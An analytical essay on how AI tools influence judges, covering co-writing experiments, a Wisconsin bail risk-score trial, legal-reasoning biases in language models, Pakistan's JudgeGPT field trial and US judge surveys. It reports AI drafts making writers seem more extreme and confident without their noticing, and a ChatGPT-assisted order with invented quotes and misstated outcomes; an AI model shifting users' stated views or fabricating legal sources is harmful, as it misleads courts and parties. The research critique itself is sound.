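Judges who draft with AI would normally receive a whole text rather than a few words at a time, and West Virginia's ethics opinion tells them to choose the ruling first. The experiment closest to that procedure is in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph in their own words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from part of this material, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

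Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. Just over half of those who did said it expressed their opinion better.

Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the same writers as 4.5 points more extreme in their views and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI versions instead of the other versions. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme, yet they approved text that did.

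The increase in confidence was largest for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure. They gained about 18 points, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. If the same pattern holds for draft judgments, the reasons of a judge who found the oven case very close will read much like those of a judge who found it easy. The bakery's lawyer would then have less information when deciding whether to appeal, and a court of appeals might not notice that the trial judge had doubts about the phone call.

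Röttger and colleagues also tried several remedies. In a second study, a pop-up warning about the distortions changed neither how often people edited nor which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the added extremity either. Training a separate model to choose the least distorting of several drafts worked better, but writers liked those drafts less. A court could accept drafts that its judges like less, but a company that sells drafting tools has more reason to care about its users' preferences.

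These results concern how the writers came across, not whether they changed their minds, so they don't show whether choosing the outcome first protects it from the AI's influence. They do suggest that choosing first does little to protect the reasons.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

A recommendation is easier to study than a draft because researchers can count how often a judge follows it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge sees people soon after their arrest and decides whether to release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps with this decision by using nine facts about a person, such as their age and prior convictions, to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

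In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed interim data from a randomized trial of this system. The judge saw the recommendation in only about half of the 1,891 cases. Because the formula produced a recommendation in every case, the researchers could also measure how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen.

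| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown. But agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 10 points. So the score probably changed some outcomes, even though the judge was free to ignore it.

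The last row shows how hard this influence would be to detect without an experiment. The judge set cash bail at almost the same rate in both groups, so a court that monitored only its bail rate would have concluded that the score made no difference. Agreement rates, by contrast, can overstate the score's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the trial followed the score 70% of the time, but the judge agreed with it that often without seeing it. Under the European Court of Justice's SCHUFA test, the question is whether a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score. Answering it here requires comparing the judge's agreement rate without the score (69.9%) to the rate with it (75.5%).

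Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder. A judge can err by requiring no deposit from someone who then misses court, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble without it. Researchers can't observe the second error because they never see how that person would have behaved without cash bail. But random assignment should make the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond the same in both groups. Subtracting the share who received a signature bond and behaved well leaves the share who received cash bail unnecessarily. The unknown share cancels out when researchers compare the groups, so they can estimate the difference in this error without knowing either group's rate.

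The researchers found no significant difference in how many mistakes the judge made with and without the score. Following the score every time would have made things worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The same was true of following Llama 3, a language model given the same facts. The judge was therefore right, on the whole, to resist the recommendations, although the researchers found no sign that the judge was especially good at choosing which ones to reject.

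A small average effect can also hide larger, opposite effects on decisions about different groups. In an earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues found little overall effect but some suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward men it rated as risky.

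The effects were also undramatic in other studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence weakened over time, whereas growing automation bias would be expected to strengthen it. Some judges also override algorithms better than others. In a study of 62 judges, a minority beat the algorithm, apparently by paying attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an out-of-state address predicts misconduct rather poorly.

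Judges do not resist all recommendations. The same review cites 1975 research in which judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges may discount the PSA because they know that it relies on only a handful of facts and not on any observation of the defendant. A draft that discusses the salesperson's note and both engineers' reports might get the kind of trust that those judges gave to prosecutors.

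### What a trial on half the cases can miss

The design of the Dane County trial may have affected how the judge responded to the score. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a single judge took part and saw the score only in even-numbered cases. The usual analysis assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the decision in the next. But people like to be consistent, and a judge who sees the score for only half the defendants might settle on a way of deciding that works without it.

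Raji and Liu turn this idea into a simple model of the probability that a judge follows the tool when the two disagree. In the simplest version, the probability is 1 if the share of past cases with a score exceeds some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 60%. In a trial that shows the score in half the cases, the judge never defers to the tool, and the researchers report that it is harmless. The court then adopts the tool for every case, the share rises to 100%, and the judge defers every time.

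Real judges are not this mechanical, and the example shows only that such a result is possible. Raji and Liu also describe two effects that could work in the opposite direction. Judges may stop responding to a tool if it labels more people high-risk than the court can handle, or if they see it make mistakes. A better trial would assign different judges to use the tool in different shares of their cases, perhaps a quarter, half and all, and check whether their willingness to follow it varies with the share. Courts that pilot AI drafting could do the same at little extra cost. Otherwise, reassuring pilot results may be a poor guide to a court where every judgment starts as a draft.

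### The leanings a draft may carry

How much harm a persuasive draft does depends on which outcome it favors. Posner and Saran report that GPT-4o followed precedent in the war crimes appeal, as the students in the original experiment had, while sympathy swayed the federal judges. Prompts designed to make it act more like a human judge failed. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the pattern held in further experiments. In one, about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, the human judges gave inconsistent answers and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

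Whether this makes the model a better or worse judge is debatable. Posner and Saran, in a passage that US bankruptcy judge Norton quotes, call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They add that GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. The second argument isn't very strong, since professionals can be better judges overall and still have handled this appeal worse. Either way, a leaning toward strict rules matters in the oven case. A draft that applies the 14-day notice clause strictly would favor the supplier, and a judge who might have excused the baker would first have to notice that applying the clause strictly was a choice.

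Newer models don't all favor the same outcome. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. When the user wasn't described as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models date from 2025, and advising a party is different from judging. Still, a court that approves a single drafting tool may adopt a position on contract law without anyone deciding to.

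The best recent models seem to make fewer errors of both kinds, excessive rigidity and unsupported discretion. *JusticeAxis* (October 2026), a benchmark, sorts each model's legal decisions by whether they come closest to a sound judgment, a rigid application of the rules or a discretionary ruling without a proper basis. GPT-5.6 came closest to the sound judgment about 94% of the time and to the rigid one about 5%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 84% and 12%. Smaller models that a court could run on its own computers did far worse. Gemma 4 31B came closest to the sound judgment in only 34% of cases and to the baseless one in 45%. A court that chooses such a model to keep its files private could get worse drafts.

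Adding a legal search tool to another small model, Qwen3.8-27B, raised its share of sound judgments from 55% to 80% and nearly eliminated the baseless ones. Its share of rigid judgments went from 15% to 18%, a difference small enough to be chance. Better access to the law apparently improves a model's ability to find a rule more than its ability to identify cases the rule shouldn't decide.

Drafts may also reflect who the parties are. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five 2025 models short stories that differed in one legally irrelevant detail. Most of the models showed a "virtuous victim" effect, rating a student as more moral if a classmate had broken her iPad, and by a wider margin than people did in earlier research. All five showed a halo effect, in which prestige influences an unrelated judgment. They awarded employees roughly one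 and a half to three times as much compensation for discrimination when the employer was a prestigious company. Human awards differed by a factor of about three, so most of the models were less biased than people on this measure. They also gave much less weight than people to whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State.

Liu ran each story only about 10 times per model, so the averages are rough. The spread between runs may matter more for courts. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million on identical facts. A judge who requests one draft sees only one of these figures and would not know that another draft might propose a very different one. Because anchors strongly affect damages, this random variation could affect the award.

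### Deciding before looking

One remedy is for judges to form and record their own view before they see any AI output. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Judge Schlegel argues that generative AI tends to build a confident case for whatever position the question implies. This suits lawyers, whose job is to persuade, but a judge who turns to it before reading the record and hearing the arguments may stop thinking critically too early. Schlegel suggests that judges start with issues where they already know the answer, to learn where the tool helps and where it works poorly.

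The co-writing research supports this advice fairly well. If suggestions influence people by arriving before they have finished thinking, then finishing first should help. Science News reports that Naaman follows this rule himself, turning to AI only after writing down his own thoughts so that he knows the initial idea was his.

But people who have committed to an answer can still give it up. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer in about 33% of trials. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Judging faces at a glance is much less demanding than deciding a case, and people have little reason to defend such an answer. No comparison group saw the AI's answer first,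 so the experiment can't show how much deciding first helped. It does show that deciding first is far from complete protection against the AI's influence, at least on a task where people are unsure.

Schlegel's argument suggests another limit to deciding before using the tool. If a tool supports whatever position the judge implies, a judge who tells it she has decided for the supplier will get a draft full of reasons to be sure of that decision. Deciding first protects against the model's leanings, but it leaves the judge's own in place and may strengthen them. The judge could reduce this risk by asking for the best case against the provisional view before requesting a draft.

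A written first view also makes the AI's influence easier to see. Suppose a judge notes that the bakery should win because of the phone call, reads the AI's draft and then rules for the supplier. The change isn't necessarily a mistake, since the draft may have pointed out a clause the judge had missed. But a court that collected such notes could count how often judges ruled differently from their first view after seeing AI output, and in whose favor. This would be weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because judges also change their minds unaided. Judges might also write vague notes unless the court kept the notes confidential and published only totals.

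The main objection to requiring a first view is the time it takes, which nobody seems to have measured for judges. If a judge handled 400 contested cases a year and spent half an hour on each first view, that would take 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. The judge must also read the file before using the tool, but this adds no time where the rules already require it, as they do in England.

Shorter notes would take less time to write, but they would also leave more of the reasoning to the model. Röttger and colleagues varied how much of the writer's own material the AI received. When it had only a number for how strongly the writer agreed, its paragraph shifted readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales. Giving it a bulleted list of reasons barely reduced the shift, to 10.2 points. A full paragraph reduced it to 6.0 points when the writer asked the AI to "improve" the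 text and 4.8 when the writer asked it to "rewrite" it. A judge who jots down the outcome and three bullet points might therefore control little beyond who wins. Writing out full reasons would restrain the model much more, but it would also require most of the work that the draft was supposed to save.

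## A field trial of an AI assistant with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Mehmood and colleagues gave working trial judges a language model to use in their jobs and recorded what the judges typed. Outsiders can almost never see such requests, so the records are useful evidence of how much work judges hand over when they can use a tool for nearly any task. The writing experiments, by contrast, mostly involved members of the public, and the Wisconsin trial involved one judge and a score.

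The researchers ran the trial with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. A tool that saves these judges time could do a lot of good.

### An assistant for all of a judge's work

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The researchers connected it to 943 statutes and more than 128,000 Pakistani court opinions, 129,235 documents in total. When a judge types a question, the program searches these documents by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the question before the model answers. Footnotes let the judge open each passage and check it.

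This design should reduce fabricated citations, but the search also determines which precedents the model receives. If the judge in the oven case asked about "failure to give written notice", the ten passages might all concern buyers who lost for that reason. Cases about sellers who gave up their right to written notice might not appear.

The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users can't see or edit. The prompt describes JudgeGPT as helping a judge "in all of his/her work", including research, summarization, drafting, translation and administrative tasks. It instructs the model to cite only cases it has been given. Mehmood and colleagues write that the prompt discourages inappropriate uses, but the published text doesn't instruct the model to refuse if a judge asks who should win a case.

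The 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, all volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a targeted course on using it
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 judges took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT

The targeted group is large because many judges wanted the tool and the academy asked for more places. The targeted group's course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus homework that required AI. Judges practiced research, summarizing and drafting, and learned to check answers against their sources. The general course covered legal search tools, machine learning and AI bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

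The judges without JudgeGPT could still use other chatbots. In a later survey, 55% of them said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore tests the effect of offering this tool and this training, not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

### Support but not substitution

Pakistan's Supreme Court discussed JudgeGPT in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* in April 2025, while the field trial was under way. Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency* (2025) quotes the Court's view that AI should "supplement and support judicial functions" but must never become "a substitute for judicial decision-making". The Court lists research, drafting and "decision making support" among the uses for AI. But if a judge asks JudgeGPT for a ruling and adopts it, it is hard to say whether the tool supported the decision or substituted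 for it.

A digest of the judgment in the High Court of Sindh's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025) uses "administrative" very broadly, giving "organizing case files and drafting decisions" as examples of administrative tasks. That may be the digest's wording rather than the Court's. The digest also reports that the Court warned against automation bias and insisted on human oversight. Quebec's courts, however, advise judges not to let AI formulate their reasons, so lawyers in the two countries have classified much the same task in opposite ways.

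The Supreme Court also called for guidelines with clear boundaries. The National Judicial (Policy Making) Committee issued them in April 2026, according to Dawn's *NJPMC issues guidelines for AI use in judicial institutions* (2026). The *National Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Institutions of Pakistan* (2026) allow AI to provide initial summaries of case documents, draft "sample legal texts" and help organize evidence. Judges must record their own independent reasoning. They must also be able to identify the AI-generated parts of a document and explain how they checked them. Judges had sent JudgeGPT the great majority of the prompts in its records before the committee issued the guidelines, so the rules had little chance to affect how they used it.

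### Closed cases, appeals and the quality of opinions

Targeted training increased use of the assistant. Judges assigned to the targeted course sent about 212 prompts each over the period measured, compared with about 25 for those who received the tool and the general course.

Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who were among the 487 assigned to the targeted course in March 2024. That share was about a fifth in the median district. They estimate that such a district closed 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have with no trained judges, which is 6.3% of the average district's 29,200. Appeals within the trial courts stayed at about 19 per 1,000 closed cases and, if anything, fell slightly.

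The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The order in which volunteers took the course was random, but the number of volunteers in each district was not. Districts with many keen judges might have sped up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between more and less exposed districts before the trial, which eases this concern, but they have only one year of data from after it began.

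The estimate also seems too large for the amount of use. The researchers' cost calculation implies that each trained judge closed about 462 more cases a year, a gain of roughly a third. At 212 prompts per judge, each prompt would have to account for about two extra cases. A judge can reuse a good template many times, but some of the increase probably has another cause.

The paper's summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, although a share can't exceed 1. This may be a labeling mistake. If it isn't, wrong values for a few districts could have distorted the estimate. The estimate stays positive when the researchers leave out any one region. It also stays positive when they replace the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges, though it is then much less precise.

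The researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the courses. A detection program classified about 15% of the text from judges without JudgeGPT as AI-generated. The share was about 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who had the tool and the targeted course. The researchers measured quality by having GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge. It rated the later one better about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and targeted course, and 42% for judges without the tool. Neither difference is firmly established, because the samples are small (191 judges for AI text and 259 for quality) and one of the paper's statistical tests can't rule out chance.

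Two Pakistani lawyers each rated the quality of the opinions in 90 of the same pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Their ratings matched the model's in about 71% of cases and each other's in 73%, so the model was nearly as good a guide to one lawyer's view as another lawyer would be. The choice of opinions is a bigger concern than the ratings, because judges may have handed in ones they were proud of. When Mehmood and colleagues registered the trial in 2024, they planned to use random samples of judgments from the academy, but they ended up using opinions that participants submitted through the course.

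Even a reliable measure of quality wouldn't show who did the judging. A clear opinion with sound reasoning could come from a judge who thought hard about the case or from one who approved the model's draft.

### What the judges typed

The chat logs come closer to answering that question. To classify them, the researchers gave a language model the prompts from each conversation in order, without JudgeGPT's answers. The model named the tasks involved and chose the judge's main intention. Nearly all the use fell into three groups:

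- **Seeking information (nearly 60%).** The judge asks about the law in general, such as the deadline for applying for a review.
- **A task the judge has specified (about a fifth).** The judge has already settled the substance and wants text produced or edited. One judge asked JudgeGPT to simplify a judgment for the parties.
- **Substantive delegation (about a fifth).** The judge supplies facts or a document and asks the model to choose the ruling, work out the reasoning or write the judgment, with little guidance. One judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case should get bail, given that an investigating officer had inserted the accused's name.

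Some of these requests clearly asked the model for a judgment. One prompt described two brothers' dispute over a business after their father's death and ended, "what should be the fate of case?" Requests to evaluate a judge's own draft or reasoning were much less common, making up about 4% of the average judge's use.

Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges don't appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is fair as a description of most of the use, but a fifth is a lot. The system handled 135,021 conversations up to May 2026, so if the proportion held throughout, about 27,000 of them delegated substantive work. (The total includes a small number of conversations by people outside the trial.)

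The figure reflects delegation by many judges, not just a few careless ones. Among the 805 judges in the chat-log data, the median judge delegated substantive work in 12.5% of conversations. At least half had asked JudgeGPT for a ruling in a specific case at least once.

These numbers have several limitations. A judge who asks for a ruling may already have a view and may ignore the answer. Some prompts were probably homework, since the trial's registration says the records would include lectures and assignments, and the paper doesn't mention removing them. Lawyers checked the quality ratings, but the researchers report no similar human check of the chat labels. Each conversation also receives only one intention label, so a question about who should win can go uncounted in a long discussion of the law.

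Use also fell, from 692 people logging in at least once in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026. Some may have found that JudgeGPT didn't help much, and others may have moved to newer chatbots. If they did move, the logs would leave out much of what judges now ask AI to do, and judges may hand more of the work to a better model.

### How training changed the requests

Compared with judges who had the tool but took the general course, judges who took the targeted course used a larger share of their requests to improve text and summarize documents, and a smaller share to ask open questions about the law. They also more often told JudgeGPT what they had decided and asked it to write the text.

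This is good evidence that training can change what judges ask for, and the last change is the most encouraging. But Mehmood and colleagues don't report that training reduced substantive delegation, and it almost certainly increased the number of prompts that delegated substantive work. If a fifth of a trained judge's 212 prompts did so, that is about 42 prompts, more than the 25 that a judge who took the general course sent for all purposes.

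The course taught that summarizing is a low-risk use and that open legal questions are risky because models may invent the answer. This advice makes less sense if the main worry is influence rather than fabrication, because a judge can look up a doubtful statement of law more easily than notice what a summary leaves out. The training may therefore have reduced errors of law while slightly increasing the judges' exposure to framing, although summaries remained a small part of their use.

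Training isn't guaranteed outside the trial. As of July 2026, Pakistan had no mandatory AI training for judges or others working in criminal justice, according to the University of Oxford's *Pakistan* (2026).

### The same requests under two kinds of rule

The table uses the task labels to compare how a task-based rule and an effect-based rule would have treated this use. The task-based rule is the list of permitted uses in Pakistan's 2026 guidelines. The effect-based rule, similar to Quebec's, forbids any use that determines the outcome or the reasons. The shares are averages across judges. Translation, critiques of legal arguments and personal use make up the remaining 5% or so.

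| Request | Share of use | Task-based rule | Effect-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the law | 40% | Allowed as legal research | Allowed, unless the answer in effect settles the case |
| Improve the judge's own text | 17% | Probably allowed as help with drafting | Allowed if the meaning stays the same |
| Write new text | 15% | Allowed if a draft judgment counts as a "sample" | Forbidden if the model chooses the reasons |
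| Find cases or statutes | 12% | Allowed as legal research | Allowed, unless a one-sided search supplies the reasons |
| Recommend a ruling | 8% | Not on the list | Forbidden if the judge relies on it |
| Summarize or analyze a document | 4% | Allowed as an initial summary or help with evidence | Depends on what the model selects or weighs |

On a generous reading, the task-based rule allows about 88% of the judges' use of the assistant. It doesn't clearly forbid the rest, because the list in the National Guidelines is explicitly incomplete. Protecting the judge's role therefore depends mostly on the guidelines' requirement of independent reasoning.

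The problem with the task names is clearest in requests for new text. "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order" and "Write a judgment for this case" are both requests for a new document. A rule that permits or forbids "drafting" treats them the same way, even though the judge has chosen the outcome in the first and may leave every decision to the model in the second.

The intention labels separate these two requests, so they are closer to an effect-based rule, but they don't match it either. The classifying model's instructions use the acquittal prompt as an example of a task the judge has fully specified. That may be right for a one-line order, but in a full judgment the model would still choose the reasons.

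A request for information can have an even larger effect. Suppose the same judge asks, "Can a seller give up its right to written notice in a phone call?" The question contains no facts about the bakery, so it would count as a request for information, which both rules would normally allow. If JudgeGPT wrongly answers no and the judge believes it, the bakery will probably lose.

Document analysis causes a similar problem because the classifying model had to classify requests as summarization if the judge pasted in the document, even when the judge asked it to find contradictions in a witness's testimony or evaluate evidence. Under Quebec's guidelines, much of that work would count as assessing credibility. The low figure for recommended rulings therefore leaves out some requests that come close to judging.

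An effect-based rule might also allow some of the requests that the researchers counted as delegation. A judge who has already written a decision could ask JudgeGPT for a ruling as a test, disagree with it and change nothing. The share of use that affected a decision could be higher or lower than a fifth, and the prompts alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Whether anyone could detect the delegation

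The trial does show that a court can detect some delegation if it provides the tool and keeps the logs, though it can't see what judges type into private accounts. When Mehmood and colleagues registered the trial, they noted that they could match each judge's rulings to the text JudgeGPT had given that judge, which would show whether a recommended ruling or a drafted paragraph ended up in the judgment. The 2026 paper reports only the share of text that looks AI-generated, which can't show whether a judge used AI to polish grammar or to supply reasons.

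Comparing the text of judges' rulings with their chats would catch a copied paragraph but miss a judge who accepted the model's answer and explained it in different words. Judges who knew about the comparison might also switch to tools that nobody logs.

### Whether different parties won

The study didn't measure whether JudgeGPT changed who won, though the researchers had hoped to. Their registration lists conviction rates and win rates for plaintiffs and defendants among the data they would seek from the courts, but the 2026 paper reports neither. The largest trial of AI in courts so far therefore leaves the influence test unresolved.

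The outcomes the researchers did measure are poor substitutes. A court can close more cases because its judges write faster or because they dismiss more claims, and the count of closed cases doesn't distinguish the two. The appeal figures show whether the losing side filed a challenge within the trial courts, but not whether that side was right. Decisions by higher courts could take several more years.

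Mehmood and colleagues write in their conclusion that they found no evidence of greater gender or pro-Muslim bias in "the case outcomes or judicial language", but the evidence they describe covers only the language. A model scored the wording of each opinion from 0 to 3 for each kind of bias, and the scores didn't differ significantly between groups. These scores could miss bias in outcomes, because a judge could rule against more women without writing anything a model would flag.

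The missing comparison should be possible, because the trial randomized which judges got the tool and when. The average participant decides about 115 cases a month, so the 182 judges without JudgeGPT would produce around 20,000 decisions in a month. Researchers could compare how often plaintiffs won in these judges' cases and in the cases of judges with the tool. They would also need to look separately at groups such as tenants, landlords and people without lawyers, because opposite effects could cancel out in the overall win rate.

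## What judges report and which cases have come to light

Outside the Pakistani trial, researchers have to rely on what judges report about themselves and on rulings that went wrong in public.

### A random sample of US federal judges

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in the US federal courts. In December 2025 they emailed the selected judges a questionnaire that took about five minutes, and 112 replied.

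According to LawNext, 61.6% of the judges who replied had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most popular was the AI built into Westlaw, a legal research database, followed by ChatGPT. The table shows some of the uses reported by the 110 judges who answered a question about how they used AI. Each judge could choose several uses.

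| Use | Share | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents, for example by asking questions about them | 15.5% | 17 |
| Summarizing text or audio | 7.3% | 8 |
| Preparing timelines | 5.5% | 6 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

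Thirty-three judges used AI for legal research, but only five said that it informed their decisions. Judges mostly research the law in order to decide cases, so AI may play a larger part in their decisions than these answers suggest. Some of the 33 may have looked up only background. Others apparently don't think of research as informing a decision, which is a problem for rules like Michigan's that rely on judges to distinguish informing a decision from making one.

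The categories for document work also overlap. A judge who asks a tool what a witness said about a contract is reviewing the transcript and arguably also summarizing and analyzing it. Jaitley and colleagues found that 31.8% of judges chose at least one of reviewing, summarizing, analyzing and preparing timelines, more than four times the 7.3% who chose summarizing. One judge described an "other" use as "Summarize large documents", though the list already had an option for that. The 7.3% figure is therefore better read as a minimum for the share of judges who use AI to summarize.

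The researchers also had trouble sorting the tasks, and noted that some uses could have gone in more than one group. They put transcription under administration and preparing questions for a hearing under "decision making", though many courts would class a list of questions as preparation.

### How far to trust the answers

Fifteen judges, more than a fifth of those who reported any use, said they used a listed tool and then said they don't use AI in their work. Three of them used a tool weekly. The fifteen may have forgotten, or they may not regard occasional searches as using AI.

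The low response rate is a bigger problem. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used AI, the share of users among all 502 would be 14%. If all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether the survey overstates or understates AI use. Judges who like AI may have been more eager to reply. But two federal judges had admitted in October 2025 that AI errors had got into their orders, so others had a reason to keep quiet. One respondent wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations.

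Chance makes the estimates for the rarest uses very imprecise. A count of two judges out of 110 is compatible with a true share of about 0.2% to 6%, even if the judges who replied were typical.

The survey is weakest on staff use. Judges reported that others in their chambers used AI somewhat more than they did, and 39.8% said that staff used it for legal research. But several didn't know whether their staff used it, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underreport their staff's use than to exaggerate it. One judge reported using no AI tools but receiving research findings from a spouse who did, so AI output can evidently reach judges who don't use the tools themselves.

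Judges also use words like "prohibited" loosely. About a fifth said they formally prohibit AI in chambers, yet one of them lets law clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. Another judge "discourages" AI but encourages using it to summarize data. A quarter had no official policy. In the comments, judges often treated summarizing as one of the safer uses, though one had heard of a colleague whose tool invented a witness while summarizing a transcript.

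### Judges who already use AI heavily

The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes hour-long, anonymous interviews with 13 state and federal judges in late 2025. The interviewers chose early adopters, so the results can't show how common any use is. All 13 agreed that judges must remain "the deciders".

The judges mainly used AI for tasks such as planning speeches and updating staff training. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some had also tried tasks "more traditionally associated with 'judging,'" including summarizing documents, suggesting questions for oral argument, and drafting opinions after deciding the case. Kerala's policy lists summarizing next to administrative help, so here again the same task is treated as clerical in one source and as closer to judging in another.

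Several of these judges treat AI like a judicial intern and give it only questions to which they already know the general answer. This is a sensible defense against invented law, but it works less well for the facts in a case file. The judge in the oven case may know that a seller can give up its right to written notice over the phone, but that doesn't help if the judge never learns there was a phone call.

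Several interviewees also stopped using AI for legal research because checking its output took as much time as it saved. This is a good reason to take seriously the worry that judges under pressure will skip the checks, since a judge who skips them saves the most time.

A few judges have described their methods publicly. Rodriguez, the Texas judge who compared Merlin with his own staff and helped write the survey, usually starts preparing for a hearing by giving the filings to an AI tool. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that the tool returns a timeline and the parties' claims, and that Rodriguez may also ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. The timeline alone would take a law clerk up to an hour to write.

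Rodriguez also described how he would start on a request to resolve an age discrimination case without a trial. He would upload everything, including transcripts of witness interviews, and ask the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory. This search can require judgment, because the parties often dispute whether a remark was discriminatory. Remarks the tool omits may get much less attention than those it lists.

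Much depends on whether the list adds to the judge's reading or replaces it. Rodriguez describes the tool as "an extra set of eyes" on top of his own preparation. If he reads the transcripts anyway, the tool may well catch a remark he would have missed. But a busier judge might read only the listed remarks, and then the tool's output determines which evidence the judge sees.

Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided, in areas of law he knows well. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, also use it to help with drafts. Patterson likes having a draft that a judge can fill out with relevant facts, case law and findings. That order of work is a little worrying, because a judge who adds findings to a finished argument will naturally look for ones that fit. But Patterson insists that a judge's own judgment must prevail,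 and his court is still testing the tools.

The same court asks its tool to analyze the law based on the parties' filings, and the output states whether good law supports a claim. Patterson presents this as help with preparation, but it would count as legal analysis under England's guidance, which advises against it.

Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). This could be fairer than using the tool in private later, if the judge tells the lawyers what it returned while they are still there to respond.

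All these judges say they make the decisions themselves, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. But most people in the co-writing experiments didn't notice that their assistant was slanted, even as their opinions shifted. So although judges can reliably report which tasks they give to AI, they are in a poor position to report how it affects them.

### Two withdrawn orders in US courts

In June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors who accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. The company's lawyers found that his opinion attributed statements to their client that it had never made. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* adds that the opinion attributed quotes to earlier decisions that didn't contain them, and reported that courts had refused to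 dismiss cases that they had dismissed. The misreported outcomes all supported Neals's ruling.

Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers complained. Their letter didn't mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. In late August he issued a new opinion that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. In a footnote, he acknowledged that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but gave no hint that AI had played a part.

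The judge confirmed AI's role only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chair, asked about it in a letter. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers had then posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual rounds of review.

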